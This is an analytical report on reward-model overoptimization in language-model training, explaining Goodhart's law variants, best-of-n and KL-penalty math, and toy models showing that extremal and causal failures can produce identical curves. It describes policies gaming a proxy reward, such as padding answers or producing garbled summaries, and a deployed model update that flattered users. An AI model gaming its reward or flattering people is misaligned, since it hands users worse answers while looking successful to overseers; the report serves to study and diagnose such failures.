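# Reading reward-model overoptimization curves as extremal or causal proxy failure

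## Reward models and the curve that rises and then falls

A reward model scores how good a response is. Developers of language models use these scores when no program can check the answer. They train the reward model on people's judgements, then adjust the language model until its responses score highly. The responses improve at first, but past a certain point they get worse while the scores keep rising, which researchers call overoptimization. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

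There are two common explanations for why quality falls while reward-model scores rise. The extremal explanation is that the reward model learned a real relation between some feature of a response and its quality, but the relation broke down when optimization pushed the feature beyond its ordinary range. The causal explanation is that the feature was correlated with quality in the training data but did not cause it. The two require different fixes, so it matters whether the curve can show which explanation is correct.

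Developers now use learned reward models alongside simpler rewards. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage of training, advises developers to make tasks checkable by a program whenever possible, because a program returns the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run. Programs mostly can't check open-ended helpfulness, so *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses a publicly available reward model for the part of its reinforcement learning that targets open-ended quality.

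### Training on comparisons

A reward model is trained on comparisons in which a labeller reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from a course on the subject, gives two answers to a request for one sentence on why the sky is blue. The preferred answer names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short wavelengths more than long ones, while the other mentions light, the atmosphere "and stuff". The label records only which answer was preferred, not why. The preferred answer is more informative, but it is also a little longer and more formal, so this pair alone would fit a reward model that rewarded any of those three qualities.

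Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected 64,832 such comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. For the reward model they took a language model that could already summarize and added an output layer that returns a single number. A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects these numbers to the labellers' choices. If response A has score r_A and response B has score r_B, then

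P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model assigned to the labeller's choice. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes this as the default objective for reward models trained on pairs.

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the difference is 1 and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. A difference of 3 would give A a 95% chance. With the difference at 1, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B, in which case the next training step lowers A's score relative to B's. Adding 100 to both scores changes nothing, since only the difference enters the formula. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) concludes more generally that comparisons can identify only differences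 in reward. So if a feature rose and fell with quality in every pair, no amount of fitting could separate the two.

The labels are noisy as well. In the summarization project, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

### Optimizing the score, and measuring how far it went

The language model that writes the responses is called the policy, and the same model before optimization is the base policy. The score being optimized is called the proxy reward because it stands in for quality.

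Best-of-n is the simplest way to optimize it. One draws n responses from the base policy, scores them all and keeps the highest. The base policy itself never changes. Reinforcement learning does change it: the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable, over many rounds. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score as the policy drifted from its starting point:

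R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_base(y|x)].

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the current policy and β the strength of the penalty. They gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's output varied, and it keeps responses close to the kind the reward model saw in training. The second reason depends on something like the extremal explanation, that scores become unreliable outside the range of the training data.

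Averaged over the responses that the optimized policy writes, the logarithm in that penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL = average over y drawn from π of log [π(y|x) / π_base(y|x)].

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are the same, and its unit is the nat when it is computed with natural logarithms. If a policy produced only responses from a subset that made up one tenth of the base policy's output by probability, and kept their relative proportions, each of those responses would become ten times as likely. The KL divergence from the base policy would then be log 10, or about 2.3 nats.

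For best-of-n there is a ready formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

At n = 10 this comes to 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40 nats, and at n = 1,000 to 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91. A hundredfold increase in sampling adds about 4.5 nats. According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, reaching 10 nats requires an n of around 60,000. On tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning had typically reached about that distance before true quality started to fall.

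Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this widely used formula is an upper bound rather than an exact value. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, so the KL divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n becomes. The bound is close when the same response is unlikely to appear twice among the n samples, which is a fair assumption for all but short answers.

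Researchers often plot results against d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling, d is 1.18 at n = 10 and 2.43 at n = 1,000. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) gives the reason for the square root. When a policy takes a small step away from its starting point, its average reward changes in proportion to the step, while the KL divergence grows with the square of the step. Reward plotted against d should therefore begin as a roughly straight line, and in the paper's training runs it was roughly straight for much of training.

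Distance from the base policy, d, is not comparable across optimization methods. Stiennon and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning gave summaries of similar quality at the same average proxy reward, even though the reinforcement-learning policy had moved farther from the base policy.

### The shape of the curve

An overoptimization curve plots gold reward against the amount of optimization. Gold reward is whatever measure the experimenters treat as the truth, whether human judgement, a known reward function, or a larger reward model. Most plots also show the proxy reward. Both rewards rise at first, then gold reward flattens, peaks and falls while proxy reward keeps rising.

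Stiennon and colleagues saw this with human judgements as the gold reward. They trained policies against an early version of their reward model, using penalties of different strengths, and asked labellers to compare the results with summaries written by people. Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, labellers preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with human judgement. At the far end of the range, 250 nats from the base policy, a plain sentence about wanting to learn gymnastics had become a tirade about a man who "stubbornly postponees" his hobby, with three question marks in the middle. The summary kept the gist of the post, but the policy used the same few stock phrases for posts about landlords, roommates and girlfriends.

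The pattern also appears in models more recent than those of 2020. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using a cheap language model to grade each answer against a list of criteria. On a separate set of medical questions, that grader's scores climbed to 72%. Scores from a stronger grader not used in training peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600.

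Overoptimization differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Lambert explains in *Lecture 9* that an overoptimized policy earns more proxy reward even on new prompts, but the proxy no longer matches the goal.

Not every flawed proxy makes true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but doesn't change the ranking, so best-of-n can never make true reward decline. Other proxies may give steady improvement, immediate decline, or a decline followed by a recovery. A peak followed by a fall is therefore evidence of a fairly specific flaw, in which the proxy's errors are tied to the responses that optimization favours.

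### Why the curve needs a gold reward

A training run looks healthy to anyone watching only the proxy reward. Scoring the same responses with a second measure that the policy is not optimizing reveals the failure. But human comparisons are slow to collect, and even the stronger grader that Yang and colleagues used cost twenty times as much as the cheap one, so they ran it only every 20 steps.

Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained one reward model on each half, optimized the policy against the first and scored it with the second. The two models' scores were similar early on but later diverged, with the second model giving the lower score. The researchers warned, however, that both models might share the same faults. If labellers in both halves favoured long answers, the second model would keep rewarding length along with the first.

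In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labellers with a large "gold" reward model, so they could get the "true" reward for any response by running that model. The gold model in such experiments is usually much larger than the proxy. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that this gap in size imitates the real situation, where human preferences are too complex for the proxy to capture in full. The gold reward is true only by definition, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out any mismatch between what labellers choose and what people actually want.

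In deployed systems, the second measure is sometimes missing. Lambert describes an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model validate almost anything a user told it. Part of the reward came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and during reinforcement learning that part outweighed the rest. The new version did well on offline benchmarks, and test users liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was off, but no evaluation measured flattery. OpenAI withdrew the update three days after releasing it.

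### Long answers, explained twice

Length comes up more often than any other feature in this literature. Studies collected in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) find that longer responses are over-represented among the preferred responses in preference data sets. Stiennon and colleagues had people edit summaries to improve them, then looked at the edits that also made a summary shorter. Human judges preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. *One Bias After Another* (2026) still finds rank correlations with length of 0.27 and 0.37 for two recent reward models. These correlations don't prove that the models are wrong, since longer answers may well be better on average.

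Suppose a reward model favours long answers. A developer optimizes a policy against it, the answers grow from 200 words to 1,000, and gold reward rises and then falls. Gao and colleagues use a similar example to sketch both the extremal and the causal explanations.

In the extremal version, length helped up to a point. The answers in the comparison data ran from perhaps 50 to 300 words, and within that range another sentence usually supplied a step or an example that the reader needed. The reward model kept giving longer answers higher scores beyond that range, where there was nothing useful left to add.

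In the causal version, length was only correlated with knowledge. Some answers came from a source that knew the subject and so had more to say. Labellers rewarded the knowledge, so longer answers tended to score higher. Choosing the longest of several natural answers might still find a knowledgeable one, but lengthening an answer without adding knowledge would not improve it, whether from 100 words to 200 or from 800 to 900.

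Both explanations can fit the same comparisons, reward model and training loss, and both can be partly true of the same feature.

A developer who thinks the failure is extremal has reason to optimize less, by using a smaller n, fewer training steps or a stronger KL penalty. The developer could instead add long answers to the reward model's training data, so that it learns where the benefit of length ends. Bai and colleagues widened the data more generally. They attributed the unreliability of high scores to a lack of data in that region, so they had crowdworkers compare responses from their newest policies and retrained the reward model on the wider range. In a controlled test with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers preferred the policy this process produced.

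If the causal explanation is right, stopping early only limits the damage, because the reward model has rewarded length from the first step. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't fix this, since length and knowledge would still occur together in them. The fix is to change the information the reward model uses, so that its score depends on signs of knowledge and length alone can't change it.

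That repair does harm when the diagnosis is wrong. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Bu and colleagues (2025) on two ways of weakening the link between reward and length: balancing the lengths in the training data, and giving length its own output. Both weakened the link, but they also lowered the reward model's overall accuracy in predicting preferences and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

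## How extremal and causal failure are defined, and where the definitions overlap

The terms "extremal" and "causal" come from *Goodhart Taxonomy*, a blog post by Scott Garrabrant that distinguishes four ways a proxy stops tracking a goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) then gave formulas for the types and divided some of them further. Neither work discusses reward models, and applying the terms to language models leaves room for confusion, mostly about the word "causal".

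### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy M equals the goal G plus noise. Selecting for high M also selects for high noise, so G improves by less than M does. Garrabrant illustrates this with basketball. Height helps, but the best player is only 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not be as good.

In extremal Goodhart, the relation between the metric M and the goal G holds in ordinary cases but fails when M is very large. For example, taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, would have struggled to play at all. His height was caused by a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet.

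In causal Goodhart, the proxy M is correlated with the goal G because G causes M or because a third factor causes both. Raising M by other means then leaves G unchanged. For example, someone who wants to be taller might notice that good basketball players are tall and start practising basketball, which would improve their skill (the proxy) but not their height (the goal).

Adversarial Goodhart needs another agent with aims of its own, such as an aspiring professional who lies about their height.

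Regressional failure can also produce a bad result at a very high M, so such a result doesn't prove that the failure was extremal. Garrabrant called the regressional type the most benign because the option with the highest M is still the best bet, but that depends on the noise. According to *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a later post on the regressional case, hard optimization is unsafe if the noise is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are not rare enough, even when the errors are independent of the goal.

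Garrabrant also gives a mathematical example of extremal failure. Draw points from a two-dimensional normal distribution in which M and G are positively correlated, and discard every point farther than R from the centre. Then take k of the remaining points and choose the one with the highest M. As k grows, sampling alone makes the chosen point's G first rise and then fall. With enough points, the chosen point lies near the edge of the disc at M = R, where G has to be close to zero. Suppose M and G each have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is 0.8 and R is 4. At M = 2, G averages about 1.6. At M = 3.9, the trend would give a G of 3.1, but no point inside the disc with that M has a G above 0.9.

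### The sampling test

Garrabrant's post includes a test for telling causal Goodhart from the other three types. If one finds a case in which the proxy is already high, instead of acting to make it high, causal Goodhart disappears and the other types remain.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use the example of carrying an umbrella to make it rain. Most of the days last year when most people carried umbrellas would be rainy, but handing out umbrellas on a dry morning doesn't make it rain. This failure is causal because it depends on forcing the proxy up. Wadlow's case is extremal, because searching the population for the tallest person, without changing anyone's height, still turns up Wadlow.

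Causal inference has a notation for this difference. E[G | M = m] is the average goal among cases where the proxy is observed to be m, and E[G | do(M = m)] is the average goal when someone sets the proxy to m. In causal Goodhart, E[G | do(M = m)] is lower than E[G | M = m]. In extremal Goodhart, E[G | M = m] itself departs from its ordinary pattern when m is large.

The test also suggests that one can avoid causal Goodhart by choosing among existing cases without changing the proxy. Garrabrant's example is picking an algorithm by its score on test inputs, since the choice doesn't affect how well the algorithm performs. Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example of causal Goodhart and thought that AI systems could easily avoid such errors, for instance by checking statistically that the proxy causes the goal before acting on it. Manheim was less confident, and argued in *Non-Adversarial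 Goodhart and AI Risks* that even randomized trials don't reveal causal structure well unless they test every combination of factors.

### Two ways to fail at the extremes

Manheim and Garrabrant describe a regulator who cannot observe G and so permits only states in which M is at least some threshold c. Raising c increases the selection pressure. Extremal Goodhart can then happen in two ways.

They call one of them model insufficiency:

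M = G(s) + G′(s).

Here s is the state of the system, and G′ is an error that stays small in the region people have observed. The same relation holds everywhere, but the proxy captures only a simplified version of it. In the paper's example, someone approximates a curve with a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms hardly matter in the observed range.

Suppose an answer of L hundred words has quality 10L − L². The straight line 6.5L + 1.5 fits this to within 1.6 points between 50 and 300 words, where quality rises from 4.75 to 21. True quality peaks at 500 words and falls to 0 at 1,000 words, where the line predicts 66.5.

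The other way is a change in regime:

G = M + x where M ≤ a, and G = M + y where M > a.

In this case the proxy may be exactly right below a. For example, wind speed varies with height differently below and above the top of the atmospheric boundary layer. If x and y are constants and y is smaller, the goal drops once as M crosses a, then rises at the same rate as before. A long decline would also require a different slope above a.

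More comparisons in the ordinary range could reveal a model insufficiency, because 10L − L² already curves slightly at lengths below 300 words. A change in regime would still go undetected, because data from below the threshold *a* contain no information about *y*.

### Three ways to break the link by acting

In the same paper, causal Goodhart comes from the regulator's own action and can occur without any misunderstanding. A regulator might use an accurate model of wind speeds to choose a site for windmills, but building many of them there changes the wind, so the model no longer applies.

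The paper divides causal failures by what the regulator acts on:

- **Shared cause.** The regulator acts on something that produces both M and G. If a teacher trains pupils in general test-taking skills, their scores on two different tests will probably correlate less than before, because the pupils now differ less in a skill that affected both. The pupils may well be better off. But one score is now a poorer guide to the other, so further optimization of it can backfire.
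- **Intermediary.** The goal affects the metric through some intermediate variable, and the regulator sets that variable directly. The metric can rise while the goal stays the same, and the two become independent.
- **Metric manipulation.** The regulator sets the metric itself, like a teacher who changes the grades.

In the causal version of the long-answer example, the writer's knowledge is the shared cause of length and quality. Giving every writer an encyclopedia acts on that cause, so answers improve, but length no longer separates informed writers from uninformed ones. Padding an answer is metric manipulation if the metric is length, but it is closer to an intermediary intervention if the metric is the reward model's score, because length then sits between knowledge and the score.

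### A mistaken causal model without a causal failure

Manheim and Garrabrant note that a regulator can be wrong about what causes what without suffering causal Goodhart. If the regulator only selects, the mistake leads to regressional or extremal failure instead.

Their main case is a shared cause, X, that the regulator has overlooked:

M ~ normal(X, σ_m²), and G ~ normal(X, σ_g²).

Let M be length, G quality and X the writer's knowledge, each measured from its average. Suppose X and the noise in M each have variance 1, and the regulator believes length produces quality. If the regulator searches for answers with M = 2, their average quality is 1, because half of the extra length reflects knowledge and half is chance. If the regulator instead pads ordinary answers until M = 2, their average quality is 0. The belief is wrong in both cases, but only the padding is causal Goodhart. Searching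 still improves quality, with only a regressional shortfall.

That improvement depends on X varying. In this model, M and G are independent among answers by equally knowledgeable writers, so picking the longest answer gains nothing. Manheim and Garrabrant say that selection at a fixed X resembles extremal Goodhart because the regime has changed.

The regulator could also overlook an intermediary, which adds noise, or another cause of the metric, such as a wordy style. Overlooking wordiness makes the regressional effect worse if wordiness varies the way the regulator expected errors to vary, and causes extremal failure if it varies differently.

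In the blog post, Manheim says of such mistakes, "This is not causal Goodhart", and adds that they are no more worrying than other regressional or extremal failures, because the same precautions work. Manheim's example of causal Goodhart is removing birds that eat crops without realizing that they also eat other pests, so the removal itself changes the number of pests.

### Best-of-n and the two meanings of "causal"

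Best-of-n selects from the responses it draws without changing them, so it can't produce causal Goodhart under the sampling test, regardless of what the reward model has learned.

The reward model may still rely on a feature that never produced quality, and best-of-n can still do harm as a result. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes such a reward as

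r = αq + (1 − α)s,

where q is the chance that a response is truly acceptable, s is a spurious feature that the preference data rewarded, and α is the weight on q. The optimized policy in this model only changes the probabilities of responses that the base policy could already write. The paper nevertheless constructs an example in which optimization lowers the true acceptance rate, although the reward had looked predictive in training.

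For example, a base policy might produce two equally likely responses, one acceptable without the feature and the other unacceptable with it. If α is 0.4, the acceptable response gets a reward of 0.4 and the unacceptable one gets 0.6. The optimized policy multiplies each response's probability by e^(r/λ), where r is the reward and λ sets how close the policy stays to the base policy, and then rescales. With λ at 0.1, the acceptable response falls from 50% of the output to 12%, even though the feature wasn't added to any response.

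Whether a reward model uses a feature that never produced quality depends on what the model learned, while whether causal Goodhart occurred depends on what the optimizer did. In best-of-n with a reward model that favors length, the model can therefore use such a feature without causal Goodhart occurring. In the windmill example, by contrast, causal Goodhart occurred because the action made an accurate model inaccurate.

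Published usage doesn't separate causal failure from extremal failure. Gao and colleagues describe causal Goodhart as a case in which "selecting on the feature" fails to raise the gold score. Even Demski and Garrabrant, who define it by intervention, introduce it with the words "the act of selecting for a proxy". *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a conference talk, uses "causal" more broadly, for the whole question of whether a proxy keeps improving the target as optimization pressure grows, which would include extremal failures.

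The *causal explanation* of a curve still means the claim that the reward model relied on a *non-causal feature*, one that never produced quality. *Causal Goodhart* is narrower and means a failure that comes from forcing the proxy up. *Extremal Goodhart* is broader than the *extremal explanation* because it covers any relation that breaks at high proxy values, causal or not. A non-causal feature can therefore lead to extremal Goodhart.

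Limiting optimization can help even when the causal explanation is right. Demski and Garrabrant describe a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction f of options drawn from a trusted distribution. If the proxy's average error on that distribution is at most c, the expected overestimate is at most c/f, whatever produced the error. For example, picking from the top 1% multiplies the average error by at most 100. Best-of-n has a similar limit because it can make a response at most n times as likely as it was before selection.

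### Whether reinforcement learning selects or intervenes

Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. The case for calling it selection rests on a result in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022). With a KL penalty, the best possible policy is the base policy with high-reward responses made more probable and low-reward ones less so. The base policy acts as a prior and the reward as evidence. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response or responses. Even this could count as selection, since best-of-n with unlimited samples would also return only top-scoring responses.

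But these results describe the ideal endpoint of training, which a real run may not reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) therefore says only that, if the result holds in practice, training with a KL penalty would amount to conditioning the base model.

The KL distance between the trained policy and the base policy matters too. Stiennon and colleagues found garbled summaries at 250 nats, and by the usual formula, best-of-n would need about 10^109 samples to get that far. The base policy gave those summaries some tiny probability, so formally the training only selected them, but no practical sampling procedure would have found them.

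In *How does gradient descent interact with Goodhart*, Garrabrant proposed testing whether the method of optimization matters. The test compares points with the same proxy score, some found by random sampling and others by local search, which repeatedly nudges a point towards a higher score. If the points found by local search have lower true values, local search makes the proxy less reliable in a way that sampling does not.

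Peter Schmidt-Nielsen and a collaborator ran a small experiment in which the true function was a small neural network and the proxy was another network trained on 50 of its values. They sampled a million points, then moved those points uphill on the proxy for 50 steps. At equal proxy scores, the moved points had consistently lower true values than the sampled ones. Taking the best of 100 random points gave the same results as plain sampling, as expected. When they trained the proxy to match the true function's slopes instead of its values, the effect reversed and the moved points did better. So the harm depended on both the search method and what the proxy had learned. The experiment is only loose evidence about reward models because it involved no language model, and reinforcement learning changes a policy's parameters rather than a finished response.

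*Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2020) gives a clearer case of intervention. A simulated dog's goal is to walk in the sun without a coat. It can read a barometer that helps predict the weather, or press a button that sets the reading to high without changing the weather. Ashton trained two standard algorithms ten times each, with the true air pressure hidden. In every run, DQN learned to press the button when the reading was low and to go out without a coat when it was high. It averaged 2.05 points. A2C in effect learned to select, since in every run it learned to wait for a naturally high reading. It averaged 4.15 points.

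Ashton suggests that DQN failed because it learns from a stored mixture of past experience, in which high readings the agent forced look the same as genuine ones. A2C learns only from experience gathered under its current policy. That advantage may not carry over to language models. Ashton's dog received the true reward, so walking in the rain lowered its reward. When a policy is trained on a reward model's scores, the score is the reward, so the policy gets no such correction.

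The effect of optimizing for length also depends on what the policy can change. In the comparison data, long answers may have come from better-informed writers. During optimization, one policy writes every answer, and its knowledge changes little while its writing habits change a lot. If it learns to write longer answers to every prompt, the effect on readers is much the same as padding, even if the change counts mathematically as selection. Best-of-n has a milder version of this problem. Its n candidates also come from one model, so length can indicate knowledge only to the extent that the model recalls more in some samples than in others.

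## What curve each explanation predicts

The extremal and causal explanations can predict the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence, so plotting that curve may not tell a developer which one is right. Under best-of-n, or under an ideal form of reinforcement learning, a feature that helps and then harms can give exactly the same curve as a feature that brings no benefit. A feature that accompanies quality without affecting it gives no fall in gold reward. Both results follow from how these methods use the proxy score.

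### What optimization changes and what it leaves alone

Take a single prompt, and let r(y) be the proxy score of a response y. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best possible policy is

π(y) = π_base(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Best-of-n has a similar formula. Let u(y) be the response's percentile, meaning the fraction of the base policy's responses that score lower, on a scale from 0 to 1. A response wins if it is one of the n draws and the other n − 1 draws all score lower. If no two responses tie, this gives

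π_n(y) = π_base(y) · n · u(y)^(n − 1).

In both formulas, the multiplier on the base probability depends only on the response's score. Suppose one response is long because its writer knew a lot, and another because its writer rambled. If the reward model gives them the same score, optimization makes both more probable by the same factor, so their proportions don't change. Optimization therefore changes only how often each score occurs, not g, the average gold reward among responses with a given score.

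For best-of-n, the policy's average gold reward is then

G(n) = ∫ g(u) · n · u^(n − 1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* contains an example with five possible outputs. In order of rising proxy score, their true rewards are 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and the base policy produces them 50%, 30%, 16%, 3.5% and 0.5% of the time. The average true reward starts at 0.31. Best-of-n at first favours the output worth 0.9, and the average reaches 0.68 at n = 8. With more samples, the rare top-scoring output is selected more often, and the average falls towards 0.1. The average under the ideal KL-penalized policy also peaks, at 0.67, and then falls. Each output's true reward stays fixed throughout. The paper also tries a proxy that gives its highest score to the most common output, which is worthless, and the average true reward then falls from the start.

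Because g comes from the base policy, researchers can draw its curve without running best-of-n thousands of times. OpenAI points out that samples from the base policy give efficient estimates of both the true reward and the KL divergence under best-of-n.

A complete best-of-n curve, with G(n) known for every n, determines g but gives no other information. Two explanations of the reward model's failure that imply the same g therefore predict the same curve, so the curve can't be used to distinguish them.

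This result holds only within each prompt. Z differs between prompts, so the average gold reward at a given proxy score, pooled across prompts, can shift even under an ideal policy. Real reinforcement learning also may not reach the ideal policy, which Garrabrant's comparison at equal proxy scores could reveal. If the trained policy's responses to a prompt have lower gold rewards than the base policy's responses with the same proxy score, training has done more than reweight the base policy's responses by proxy score.

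### Which shapes are possible

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) use the formula for G(n) to predict a curve's shape from the slope of g at the lowest and highest percentiles. If g rises at both ends or falls at both, they predict that gold reward moves in one direction throughout. If g rises at the bottom and falls at the top, they predict that gold reward rises and then falls.

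As n grows, the winner almost always comes from the highest percentiles, so if g drops there, gold reward must eventually fall.

The condition at the bottom is less reliable because even a single draw can come from any percentile. Suppose g climbs from 0 to 1 over the lowest 5% of scores and then declines steadily to 0 over the rest. Gold reward falls from 0.50 at n = 1 to 0.35 at n = 2, even though g climbs at the bottom. The correlation between gold reward and proxy percentile among the base policy's responses is a better guide, because going from one sample to two raises gold reward exactly when that correlation is positive.

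Khalaf and colleagues also state that the curve can turn at most once, but this requires the further condition that g itself turns at most once. For example, if gold reward is 1 between the 50th and 60th percentiles and in the top 1%, and 0 everywhere else, average gold reward rises from 0.110 at n = 1 to 0.130 at n = 2, falls to 0.088 at n = 7, and then climbs towards 1. A measured fall therefore doesn't guarantee further decline.

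In one of their experiments, they generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and set the true reward equal to the proxy, except among the highest scores, where true reward went down as the proxy went up. Best-of-n made the true reward rise and then fall. The setup resembles the extremal explanation, since the proxy is accurate in the ordinary range and misleading at the top. But the curve would have been the same whatever caused that relationship between proxy and true reward.

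For the ideal KL-penalized policy, the slope of average gold reward against 1/β equals the covariance between gold and proxy rewards among the policy's own responses. As the penalty weakens, average gold reward peaks where the two rewards become uncorrelated, and beyond that point they are negatively correlated. The summarization project described earlier found such a negative correlation under heavy optimization. Since the covariance also depends only on g, it fits either explanation.

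### A feature that does nothing

Three small models, constructed for this report, illustrate this for length. In each, L is an answer's length and I is how much its writer knows about the subject. Both are normally distributed across the base policy's answers and measured in standard deviations from their mean. The reward model scores answers only by length, so the proxy is L.

In Model 1, length does nothing for the reader:

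gold = I, with a correlation of 0.6 between I and L.

An answer one standard deviation longer than average comes, on average, from a writer 0.6 standard deviations more knowledgeable. So g(L) = 0.6L.

Best-of-n picks the longest of n answers. The expected largest of ten standard normal draws is 1.54, according to a University of Washington table. For 100, 1,000 and 10,000 draws, the formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives about 2.5, 3.2 and 3.9. Multiplying these four values by 0.6 gives gold rewards of about 0.92, 1.50, 1.94 and 2.31. Gold reward is always 40% below the proxy, which is the regressional shortfall, but it keeps rising without limit as n grows, at a slowing rate.

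Padding an answer still doesn't raise gold reward, because it increases L but leaves I unchanged. A reinforcement-learning run might first favour long answers by knowledgeable writers and later learn to pad everything. Gold reward would then fall, but not below the base policy's average of 0.

The simplest version of the causal explanation, in which the reward model relies on an inert feature, therefore can't explain a fall under best-of-n. It also can't explain a policy that ends up worse than the base policy, which would require the long answers to contain something that harms the reader.

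### The same curve from two causes

Model 2 is extremal. Length really does help, but with diminishing returns, and eventually it hurts:

gold = L − 0.2L².

Gold reward peaks at 2.5 standard deviations above the average length. The reward model has learned the rising part of this curve and extended it as a straight line.

In Model 3, length brings no benefit. Knowledge helps the reader, and an unusual length is a nuisance:

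gold = (5/3)I − 0.2L², again with a correlation of 0.6 between I and L.

Among answers of length L, average knowledge is 0.6L, and (5/3) × 0.6L = L. So the average gold reward at length L is

g(L) = L − 0.2L²,

exactly as in Model 2. The reward model scores length alone, so by the reweighting result the two models must have the same curve.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Model 1: length does nothing | Model 2: length helps, then hurts | Model 3: length brings no benefit and can hurt |
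|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.50 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 1.94 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Reinforcement learning doesn't separate them either, if it reaches the ideal policy. Multiplying a standard normal distribution by e^(L/β) moves its average from 0 to 1/β and leaves its spread alone. Call the new average m. The KL divergence is m²/2, so m = √2·d. In Models 2 and 3, the gain over the base policy is

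m − 0.2m² = √2·d − 0.4d².

The gain peaks at d = 1.77, or 3.125 nats, where the average answer is 2.5 standard deviations longer than before. It falls to zero at 12.5 nats, and beyond that the policy is worse than the base policy. Gao and colleagues fitted the same kind of formula, a multiple of d minus a multiple of d², to their best-of-n results. In Model 1, the gain increases linearly with d, as 0.85d.

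Models 2 and 3 can be indistinguishable even when we look at individual answers instead of averages. In Model 2 as stated, answers of the same length all have the same gold reward, while in Model 3 their gold rewards vary with the writer's knowledge, with a standard deviation of 4/3. But real gold rewards vary for many reasons, and if we add independent normal noise with that standard deviation to Model 2, the joint distribution of length and gold reward becomes identical in the two models. Collecting more unedited answers and scoring them for length and quality would then not help.

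There is also a whole range of cases in between. For any b from 0 to 1, the formula

gold = bL + ((1 − b)/0.6)·I − 0.2L²

gives the same g and so the same curve. Here b is the share of the apparent benefit of length that length really causes. Model 2 has b = 1 and Model 3 has b = 0.

The sampling test doesn't distinguish Model 2 from Model 3. In both, the failure appears when someone merely finds cases with a high proxy value, so both are extremal Goodhart, even though the causal explanation is right about Model 3.

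### The dose-response test

Separating the two explanations requires changing length directly. A counterfactual edit rewrites a response so that one feature changes and everything else stays the same. A dose-response test makes such edits at several levels of the feature and measures gold reward at each level.

The table below gives the average gold reward for average-length answers edited to be longer, with naturally long answers for comparison. Length is in standard deviations above average.

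| Length | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural answers, Models 2 and 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Edited answers, Model 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edited answers, Model 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Edited answers, Model 3 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.8 | −1.8 | −3.2 |

In Model 2, lengthening answers by editing produces the same rise and fall in gold reward as among natural answers. In Model 3, gold reward falls from the first added words, because the edit adds length without the knowledge that usually comes with it. In the mixed cases, edited answers have an average gold reward of bL − 0.2L², which peaks at 2.5b standard deviations above average length. If b is 0.4, best-of-n still peaks where answers are about 2.5 standard deviations longer than average, but lengthening an answer by editing stops raising gold reward at one standard deviation above average.

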